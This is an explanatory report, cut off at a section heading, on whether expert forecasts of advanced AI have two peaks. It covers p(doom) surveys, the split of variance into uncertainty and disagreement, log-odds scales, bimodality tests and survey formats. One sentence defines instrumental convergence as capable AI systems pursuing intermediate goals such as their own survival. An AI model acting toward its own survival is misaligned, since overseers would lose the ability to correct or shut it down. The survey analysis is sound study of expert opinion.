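# How to communicate two-peaked forecasts of advanced AI to policymakers and the public

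## What does it mean for an AI forecast to have two peaks?

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Governments and companies want them for decisions that they cannot postpone. There are not enough past cases to calculate probabilities from, so most of these forecasts rest on judgment. In expert elicitation, the formal way of collecting that judgment, an organiser chooses specialists, asks them all the same carefully worded questions and records their answers as probabilities. Other fields with little data use it too. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* presents it as one of the few options left when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

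Two large surveys show what this looks like for AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One main subject was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as arriving when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist while most people still had their jobs. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) put monthly questions to 339 experts and, for comparison, to 60 superforecasters, who are people with a record of very accurate forecasts. Most of these superforecasters had finished a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

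People usually call two different patterns in AI forecasts "bimodal", or two-peaked, which makes them easy to confuse. In the first, a forecast assigns substantial probability to both a very good future and a very bad one. In the second, experts are divided over how likely a catastrophe is. A single average hides both patterns from the people who have to act on it.

### The terms, from one small forecast

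Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for an economy's yearly growth in the 2030s:

| Yearly growth | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 25% |
| 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |

The table is a probability distribution. It lists every outcome that the forecaster thinks possible with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The mode is the most probable value, here 2%. The median is the value at which the running total of probability first reaches or passes 50%. The total is 45% for growth of 2% or less and 70% for growth of 3% or less, so the median is 3%. The mean, or average, is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability, here 3.35%. Almost a third of that comes from the one-in-ten chance of 10% growth.

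The median is the 50th percentile, and other percentiles are defined in the same way. The 90th percentile of this forecast is 4%, because the forecaster sees a 90% chance that growth will be 4% or lower.

With finer steps, the table becomes a curve whose peaks mark the values where probability is concentrated. A two-peaked forecast has most of its probability in two separate regions, with little between them. The peaks can differ in height. Whether the one-tenth probability at 10% growth counts as a second peak is a judgment call, but it clearly would if the forecaster moved half the probability there.

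### Three patterns with one name

An outcome distribution spreads one person's or one group's probability over possible futures, from very bad to very good. It has two peaks if the probability is concentrated at both ends. The essay *why i do not have bimodal prediction on future value* describes, and disagrees with, the starkest version, which it takes to be the standard story among rationalists, an online community with a long interest in AI risk. In that story, people either solve the problem of controlling AI and reach something close to utopia, or they fail and lose nearly everything of value. The curve then has one peak near 0% of the future's possible value and another near 100%. Milder mixtures of hope and fear are common. Among respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues who thought good outcomes likelier than bad, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, though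 a 5% chance, while worrying, is hardly a peak.

People also use "bimodal" to describe the experts themselves, usually based on their answers about p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. If a chart shows the possible answers from 0% to 100% along the bottom and each expert as one dot, two peaks mean that the experts form two camps, one with low estimates and one with high estimates. Each peak shows where many experts' answers fall, whereas a peak in an outcome distribution shows where probability is concentrated.

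Estimates of the probability that AI leads to "doom" vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, through about 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Such numbers reached a much wider audience in September 2026, during a public argument over the odds of extinction. They are harder to compare than they look because, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is often quoted at 50%, but that was his estimate of the chance that humanity would somehow have ruined its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance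 of extinction at about 20%. Hinton has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% as his view all things considered.

Whether experts form two camps or are just widely spread out is a separate question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* equates these with a low and a high p(doom), which goes beyond the data. Field's clusters are sets of beliefs that tend to occur together, based on people's agreement with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Beliefs can occur together even if people's probability estimates don't cluster at two ends of the scale.

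A p(doom) also leaves most of the outcome distribution unspecified. Someone who answers 10% may put the other 90% on utopia or on a world much like the present one.

Finally, a forecast of something measurable can have two peaks. A forecaster might put half the probability near 2% yearly economic growth, for a world in which AI remains a useful tool, and half near 15%, for one in which it automates research, with very little at 7% or 8%. This forecast doesn't measure whether the future is good, since very fast growth could come before either a catastrophe or general prosperity. One expert on the panel of Murphy and colleagues described a state of mind that could lead to such a forecast: "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives". One narrative is that AI is overhyped and short of training data, and the other is that people are clinging to the idea that only humans are intelligent.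 But a forecaster torn in this way may equally well settle on one broad peak.

### Same average, different panels

Suppose only two outcomes are possible, one very good and one very bad, and two panels of ten experts forecast which will happen. In panel A, every expert gives each outcome a 50% chance. In panel B, five experts are certain of the good outcome and five are certain of the bad one. Both panels average 50/50, but the experts in panel A agree that they do not know what will happen, while those in panel B are all certain and half of them are wrong.

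Economists keep the two conditions apart. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, use "uncertainty" for the variance of one forecaster's own distribution and "disagreement" for the dispersion of forecasts from person to person. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance adds the two parts together:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

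Here X is an expert drawn at random from the panel, and Y is an outcome drawn from that expert's forecast. The left side is the variance of the experts' pooled forecast. The first term on the right is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures within-expert uncertainty. The second is the variance of the experts' means, which measures between-expert disagreement.

If we code the good outcome as 1 and the bad as 0, a forecast that gives the good outcome a probability of p has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). In panel A, each expert's forecast has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the means do not vary because all ten equal 0.5. In panel B, each expert's forecast has a variance of 0, but the means are five 1s and five 0s, each 0.5 away from the overall mean, so their variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The table adds a panel C, in which five experts give the good outcome 90% and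 five give it 10%.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the good outcome | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Within-expert uncertainty | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Between-expert disagreement | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Murphy and colleagues applied the same law to real AI forecasts. They asked each expert for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, fitted a curve to the three values and pooled the curves. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Experts' own uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between them for the other 47%. For 2025 the within-expert part had been 65%, so disagreement made up more of the total as the forecasts reached further ahead. Over all questions of this type the split was 49% within and 51% between,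 roughly halfway from panel A to panel B. Among members of the public only 37% was within, so disagreement made up more of the total than it did among experts.

Those shares depend on the curves, and three percentiles are not enough to determine a curve's tails. But the raw answers to the work-hours question also suggest that the experts disagreed with one another about as much as the typical expert was uncertain. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, while the typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%.

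The between-expert share of the variance can be large even when experts don't fall into camps. Ten experts at even intervals from 5% to 95% produce the same share as two groups of five at about 21% and 79%. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual answers.

Splitting the variance this way can also make a serious disagreement look trivial. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. If the groups are the same size and everyone in a group gives the same answer, the total variance is about 0.110, and disagreement between experts accounts for only about 0.016 of it, or 14%. Nearly all the rest comes from the concerned group's own uncertainty, because uncertainty is greatest at a probability of 0.5 and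 0.25 is much closer to that than 0.001 is. For rare events, policymakers learn more from the experts' actual probabilities than from the percentage split.

Disagreement alone is no better as a measure of total uncertainty, since the forecasters in panel A don't disagree at all. In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, total uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future shocks that would affect all their forecasts at once. How closely disagreement approximates total uncertainty therefore depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead the forecasters are looking. Disagreement is a poor proxy in forecasts of advanced AI, where conditions are unstable and forecasters are looking far ahead.

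### What the difference changes for a decision

Suppose the bad outcome would cost a country 100 and a safeguard costing 40 would prevent it. At a 50% risk, the expected loss is 50, so the country should buy the safeguard. If it must choose today and has no reason to trust one expert over another, this holds whether it consulted panel A or panel B.

The difference between the panels matters once there is time to investigate. One camp in panel B is right. If the country learned which one before paying for the safeguard, it would need the safeguard only half the time, and its expected cost would fall from 40 to 20. An inquiry into why the camps differ is therefore worth up to 20, though usually less, because real inquiries seldom settle such questions fully. Until the inquiry ends, the country still has to hedge by choosing measures that turn out tolerably under either outcome. In panel A there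 is no disagreement to investigate, so the country can do little besides hedge unless someone finds new evidence.

Field suggests that experts fall into two camps partly because some have had less exposure to the arguments than others. Only 21% of the surveyed experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that highly capable AI systems with different final aims would still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. If unfamiliarity lowers people's estimates, explaining the ideas should narrow the gap. But it may instead be that worried people read more about what worries them. The survey is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because only about a tenth of those Field approached responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship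 programme.

Lohn proposes finding where experts disagree by dividing each expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will occur, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The probability of catastrophe is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. A sceptic with 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 gets 0.001, while a concerned expert with 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 gets 0.25. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people can see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and still differ 250-fold in their probabilities. Debating that evidence would not resolve their disagreement, which is only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown.

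Panel A is harder to interpret for the same reason. An expert may answer 50% because they understand the process well and consider it a coin toss, or because they know almost nothing about it. In the first case, only hedging helps, but in the second, research into AI itself could still change all ten experts' estimates.

For a panel like B, analysts can also choose not to average the forecasts. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a work on river restoration, treats large differences between experts as possible signs of different schools of thought. It suggests that it may be best to keep such judgments separate, so that analysts can see how each one affects the assessment. With the figures above, a minister who hears only "50%" does not learn that the safeguard wastes 40 if the optimists are right and saves 60 if the pessimists are.

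## Do expert forecasts of AI really pile up at both extremes?

Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers is the largest body of evidence on whether individual researchers hold two-peaked forecasts. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered in October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them were "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

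Of those who answered, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

The 64% figure is evidence of mixed expectations, which fall well short of two peaks, since it would include a researcher who gave 1% to each extreme and 98% to "neutral". The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean 9%, while the median for extremely good ones was 10%. Across the five categories, the medians are highest among the milder outcomes and lowest for the extremely bad one, so they do not form a U.

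But medians for separate categories need not add up to 100%, and together they may not match anyone's forecast. Some individuals could still have a U-shaped forecast, though the published figures limit how many. Of the respondents, 38% gave the extremely bad outcome at least 10%, and another 20% gave it between 5% and 10%. Even if they all chose the lowest number in their range, they account for 4.8 percentage points of the 9% mean, leaving 4.2. Each 1% of respondents who gave that outcome a third of their probability instead of a tenth would add about 0.23 points, so at most about 18% can have given it a third or more. Some of those must have been pessimists with a single peak at the bad end rather than a U-shaped forecast.

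Some individual forecasts do put high probabilities at both extremes. Grace and colleagues plotted 800 individual answers side by side, which showed that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. But only a minority can have made strongly two-peaked forecasts.

Older surveys with nearly the same five options had similar results, with one exception. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013. The table gives each group's mean answers in percent. The last row gives the medians from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, as quoted by Grace and colleagues.

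| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence conferences (72 people) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference (43) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Greek AI association (26) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited AI authors (29) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues (524, medians) | 20 | 27 | 16 | 10 | 2 |

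Only the first row is clearly high at both ends. The most-cited authors had one peak, at "on balance good". The conferences in the first row attracted people who wanted the field to aim directly at general, human-like intelligence, a minority position at the time. Participants also knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted the meetings, and 65% of participants replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. As in panel B, a group's average forecast can be high at both ends just because the group mixes enthusiasts with pessimists.

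More recent forecasts do support the idea behind a two-peaked outcome distribution, that powerful AI increases both the potential benefits and the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which publishes results from Murphy and colleagues' expert panel, reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) that the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* links rapid progress to a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

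### Are there two camps?

Experts have disagreed about the danger for at least fifty years. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll of 67 computer scientists that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, conducted in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the others "substantial". These answers may not reflect two camps, because a person who thinks the risk is 5% and one who thinks it is 50% could both choose "substantial", and Michie's brief account does not mention an option between "negligible" and "substantial".

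In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 AI models a question from the survey by Grace and colleagues and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it. The question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers' answers had a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

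That spread is enormous, but it would have been larger, with a standard deviation of about 37 points, if every researcher had answered either 0% or 100% and the mean had still been 16.2%. By the law of total variance, disagreement between the researchers accounts for about 39% of the variance in their pooled forecast, and uncertainty within individual researchers' forecasts accounts for the other 61%. Disagreement accounted for about half the variance on the panel of Murphy and colleagues, whose questions were mostly about nearer and more measurable things.

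Comparisons between groups give a stronger impression of camps, but the group medians in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, look more like a series of steps than two separate clusters. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 0.38% for 88 superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts, about eight times as high. The AI experts' median is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk fell between these two groups, with a median of 2%, and 15 specialists in existential risk in general had a median of 4.75%.

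The 250-fold gap that Lohn cites is much wider. It comes from an adversarial collaboration, an exercise in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI discussed the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the worried group's figure about 170 times the sceptics'. This failure to converge suggests that the two sides were not simply unaware of each other's arguments. The size of the gap is less informative, because the organisers recruited people who already disagreed. The exercise therefore cannot show how many experts hold either view, or how many are somewhere in between.

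The "tool" and "agent" clusters in Field are based on a chart that links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. Such links would also appear if experts' views ranged continuously from relaxed to worried. The most relaxed experts would accept the "tool" statements, the most worried would accept the "agent" statements, and those in the middle would half-accept both.

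The answers to the individual statements do not suggest a sharp split either. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If half had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, the standard deviation would be 2. If answers had been spread evenly over all five options, it would be 1.41. The highest standard deviation Field reports is 1.32, for "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Two equal camps at 2 and 4 would produce a standard deviation of only 1, so these figures do not rule out a milder split.

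The average response to that statement varied by occupation, from 1.29 for AI safety researchers to 2.71 for people in industry and 2.93 for academics. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, but a survey with equal numbers of safety researchers and academics would look far more divided.

### The same poll on another scale

Even a chart with a peak at each end would not prove that experts form two camps, because the number of peaks depends on the scale. The usual alternative to probability is log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

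log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has log-odds of −2.2, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9. Probabilities above 50% mirror these, so 90% has log-odds of +2.2.

Log-odds are a good scale to use because of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Under this rule, each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, wherever a person starts. Experts who don't divide into camps might all consider the same twenty arguments about AI risk but weigh each one a little differently. These small differences would add up, and the experts' log-odds would tend to form a single bell-shaped hump.

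Converting the hump from log-odds back to probabilities changes its shape, because equal steps in log-odds cover smaller ranges of probability near 0% and 100%. A step from 0 to 1 covers the range from 50% to 73%, while a step from −4 to −3 covers only 1.8% to 4.7%. The outer parts of the hump therefore crowd into the end columns of a bar chart. If the hump is centred on 50% and has a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, 23% of experts land in the column from 0% to 10%. The next four columns hold 9%, 7%, 6% and 5%, and the upper half mirrors the lower, with another 23% between 90% and 100%. A reader would see two opposing camps, even though the log-odds form a single hump. Any bell-shaped hump centred on 50% turns into two peaks once its standard deviation in log-odds exceeds √2, or about 1.4.

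This objection is mathematically sound, but AI researchers' answers are not centred on 50%. The median in Kauk is 5%, and 5% of researchers gave answers above 70%. A bell curve in log-odds matches both figures if it is centred on 5% and has a standard deviation of about 2.3. Although fitted only to those two figures, the curve implies a mean of 15.5% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, close to the actual 16.2% and 23 points. When converted to probabilities, it has one peak, very close to 0%, and slopes downward from there to 100%.

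So the published summary of the largest poll fits a single population of researchers whose views vary widely. It may also fit two overlapping groups, a possibility that only the individual answers could rule out.

The log-odds scale can also separate groups that look close together on a probability axis. The adversarial collaboration's opening medians of 0.1% and 25% are only two columns apart on a bar chart with ten equal columns, but they are 5.8 apart in log-odds. Two equally large bell-shaped groups with the same standard deviation show two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, or more than 4.6 with the standard deviation of 2.3 given above. The gap in the adversarial collaboration was well above that at the start, as one would expect from its recruitment, and was still above it after the debate, at 5.3. The superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament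 were only 2.1 apart, so a chart of both together would have one peak unless the members of each group agreed with each other much more than AI researchers in general do.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Expected losses rise in proportion to probability, so a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on a safeguard should look at probabilities. Log-odds are more useful for finding out whether experts reason differently. However, an answer of 0%, which a fair number of researchers gave, can't be plotted on a log-odds scale because its log-odds would be minus infinity. Kauk uses a logarithmic axis for the probabilities and plots every answer of 0.1% or less at its lower edge. This is reasonable, but a hasty reader could mistake the pile at the edge for a camp of like-minded experts.

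### Peaks that come from the survey

The results depend most on who is surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of its forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Among the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 38% gave at least a 10% chance. Epoch AI describes its forecasters, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

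Leaders of that community are even more worried. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. People who think the risk is tiny rarely work on reducing it, so a low median would have been surprising. Plotting these 59 answers alongside those of a similar number of superforecasters may well produce two peaks, but the peaks would reflect who was asked. The questions also differ, since humanity could lose control permanently and still survive.

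The summit's own answers may have a second peak. The most common range was 20–29%, but about 15 people, roughly a quarter of the total, answered 50% or above, including nine at 70% or more. This second cluster is weak evidence of a separate camp, because it consists of few people spread over a range five times as wide as the most common one.

Some peaks come from people rounding their answers. The median answer to the extinction question in Kauk was 5%, so at least half of the researchers who answered it said 5% or less. Grace and colleagues report that 47% said 10% or more, which leaves at most 3% strictly between 5% and 10%. The smooth curve from the previous section would put about 13% there. The obvious explanation is that people who thought "somewhere around 7%" wrote 5% or 10%. On a finely divided chart, this rounding produces two tall columns with almost nothing between them, but the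 gap is not good evidence of rival schools of thought. A column at 50% needs similar care, since some people may choose 50% to mean that they have no idea.

Unequal answer options can also make a single-peaked distribution look two-peaked. Suppose a pollster offers four choices: below 1%, 1–5%, 5–10% and above 10%. The single-peaked curve would put 24%, 26%, 13% and 37% of researchers in them. A chart of these shares would have a low peak at 1–5% and a higher one at above 10%, because the "above 10%" option covers ninety percentage points and the 5–10% option only five. Real surveys also have unequal options. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% of the 123 people who answered chose "more than 50 years", which has no upper limit, and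 another 41% chose "never".

The five outcomes Grace and colleagues used have no measurable width. "Extremely good" might cover everything from the end of poverty to a civilisation spread across the galaxy. A respondent who reads it broadly will put more probability there than one who reads it narrowly, even if both expect the same future. A high bar at one end of such a scale may therefore reflect how broadly respondents read the label more than what they expect to happen. Question wording can also shift answers.

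### Tests for a second peak

Statisticians have formal methods for deciding whether a set of numbers has more than one peak. The best known is Hartigan's dip test. Let F(x) be the share of experts who answered x or less. The dip D is the distance between F and the closest curve G that has only one peak:

D = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

For each possible single-peaked distribution, analysts find the largest difference between its running total and that of the real answers. The dip is the smallest of these differences. A dip near 0 means that one peak describes the answers well. The highest possible value is 0.25, which occurs when half the panel says 0% and half says 100%. To judge whether a dip could be due to chance, analysts compare it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution.

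A simpler measure is the bimodality coefficient:

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same distance, and extreme values raise it. There is a correction for small samples. The split panel scores 1, and a flat distribution scores 5/9, or about 0.56. Analysts commonly treat a score above 5/9 as a sign of two peaks.

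Both methods can mislead with AI forecasts. Lopsided distributions have high bimodality coefficients even if they have only one peak. The single-peaked curve that fits the researchers' answers scores about 0.78, well over the threshold, so the coefficient would wrongly indicate more than one peak. The dip test is less affected by lopsidedness, but it is sensitive to heaps at round numbers, which an analyst would have to smooth out first. It can also give different results for probabilities and log-odds, for the reasons above, so a convincing analysis would report both.

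No AI survey appears to have reported either test. Kauk found that researchers' answers vary more than those of AI models, with a standard deviation five times as large, but widely spread answers can have any number of peaks. The individual answers that Grace and colleagues collected are publicly available, so someone could run both tests without a new survey.

### Forecasts of measurable things

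The evidence is thinner for quantities such as dates or the size of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026 for the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which leaves 30% for everything lower. These averages show no sign of a gap between "just another technology" and "the end of the world as we know it".

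An average could hide such a gap in individual forecasts, but over half of the experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 now give level 8 their highest probability. Superforecasters gave almost the same average distribution as the experts, with 34% on level 8. In 2022, the two groups' forecasts of extinction were far apart. If they still disagree about extinction, the disagreement is more about how dangerous a transformative technology would be than about whether AI will be one. The scale does not distinguish good effects from bad.

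Timelines come closer to having a second concentration of probability, far in the future. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined roughly as AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. For the case where it arrives this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance that it arrives after 2100 or never is 20%. A "not this century" column at the end of a chart would therefore stand out, but it would have no end date, and these figures combine medians from separate questions.

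The analysis usually rules out a second peak. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on a timeline and fitted a gamma distribution to them, which has at most one peak. If a researcher believes that current methods will either produce high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2035 or fail, and that HLMI would then take another century, the fitted curve would turn this forecast into one long slope.

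### A verdict on each claim

Individual researchers do see both extremes as possible, but those surveyed in 2023 did not typically expect either triumph or disaster with little in between. At most about one in five could have put a third or more of their probability on the extremely bad outcome. A briefing could fairly use a U-shaped curve to show a particular person's view or to illustrate a particular scenario, but presenting it as the view of the AI profession would be a misrepresentation.

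Published estimates of p(doom) fit one lopsided spread, with most researchers at 10% or below and a long tail of much higher answers. The claim that experts form two camps is unproven. Clear camps appear mainly where organisers recruited from both sides or compared communities with very different views. The disagreement still matters, because an official who hears only "5%" won't learn that, among twenty AI researchers, one would probably put the risk at 70% or more and at least one at zero.

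Nobody can say yet whether expert forecasts of measurable quantities pile up at both extremes. The one detailed distribution of AI's impact has a single peak, and the usual methods for date forecasts would have hidden any second peak.

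## Which ways of asking experts let two peaks show?

The form of a survey question affects how much of a two-peaked forecast shows in the answer. Suppose a researcher sees a 60% chance that current methods will lead to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between 2 and 14 years from now. If those methods fail, she expects HLMI to arrive between 80 and 120 years from now. Within each period, she considers every year equally likely. The table shows her answers in five question formats.

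| Format | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 60% |
| Years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | 4, 12 and 110 |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 40%, 60% and 60% |
| 100 balls, each worth 1%, in six 20-year bins | 60, 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20 |
| Scenarios with weights | 60% on 2–14 years, 40% on 80–120 years |

The bins and the scenarios show the long gap in her forecast. The chances within 10, 20 and 40 years partly show it, because her probability doesn't rise between years 20 and 40. Her answers in the first two formats could also come from someone whose forecast has one peak and a long tail.

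### One probability of one event

For an event that either happens or doesn't, a single probability gives an expert's whole forecast. Together, the experts' answers can show whether they form camps, as long as the organisers keep the individual numbers.

Wording still affects the answers. Grace and colleagues gave three versions of their extinction question to random groups of researchers. Asked about AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 47% gave more than a 10% chance. Asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI, 51% did. The second version is narrower, so its probability cannot logically be higher. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the group given the narrower wording did not give lower estimates.

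Adding a date to the question can make experts look split into two camps when they aren't. Ten experts might each be nearly certain of the decade in which AI will be able to do every job, with one expecting it in the 2050s, the next in the 2060s, and so on up to the 2140s. Their dates are evenly spread, but if a pollster asks for the probability that it happens by 2100, five will answer nearly 100% and five nearly 0%.

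This may explain part of a result in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the survey by Grace and colleagues. For 2080 and 2100, respondents' probabilities that all occupations could be fully automated clustered near 0% and near 100%. Adamczewski calls opinion on this question extremely polarised. The answers about HLMI, which was defined by tasks rather than occupations, were not so strongly split at any date. The clusters may reflect two schools of thought, or just many confident people with widely spread dates. Plotting each person's median date would help to tell which. Checking the original answers would also help, because the charts show probabilities from curves fitted to those answers.

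### Three points and a fitted curve

The timeline questions in Grace and colleagues' survey came in two versions. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the number of years. The other half received fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40, and supplied the probabilities. The gamma distribution that the analysts fitted to each person's three points has this density at time t:

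f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Here k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and the constant Γ(k) helps make the total probability 100%. The curve can't have two peaks, whatever the values of k and θ. If k is above 1, it rises to a peak at t = (k − 1)θ and then falls. If k is 1 or less, it falls from the start.

The researcher in the table would give 4, 12 and 110 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which for her has k of about 2.1 and θ of about 6.6. It passes almost exactly through her first two points but reaches 90% after 27 years instead of 110. It puts about 41% of the probability between years 14 and 80, where she put none, and about 0.01% after year 80, where she put 40%.

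Fits to real answers had the same problem. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the curve fitted two points well but was far off at the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

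This does not discredit the survey's headline dates, because the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass through all three points. But the gamma distributions do distort the shape of individual forecasts, and flexible curves correct only some of that distortion. A smooth curve through 4, 12 and 110 years would still put probability in the middle of the researcher's gap, since none of her three answers rules that out.

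Asking about fixed years has an advantage because the answers can show a gap between peaks. Someone who gives 60% for both 20 and 40 years is saying that the event is unlikely to happen in between. An analyst could use the public survey data to count the respondents who gave the same probability for two dates, leaving out answers of 0% and 100%. Some of them may have repeated a number without much thought, but the count would give a rough idea of how common such gaps are.

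The two versions also produced very different dates. On average, respondents given fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the difference comes from the format. The gap between asking about tasks and asking about occupations was larger still. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for the automation of every occupation, although the two should arrive at about the same time. A chart that mixes answers to different versions could therefore have two peaks even if everyone held much the same view. Analysts can check for this only if the data record which version each person received.

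Murphy and colleagues ask for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which leave out the outer quarters of a forecast, where a smaller second peak would be. Suppose an economist puts 80% on yearly growth of about 2% and 20% on about 15%. All three percentiles will be close to 2%, so the data won't show the possibility of explosive growth. Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles as well would show it, but not whether the economist gives any probability to growth rates between the two peaks.

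### Dividing 100% among outcomes

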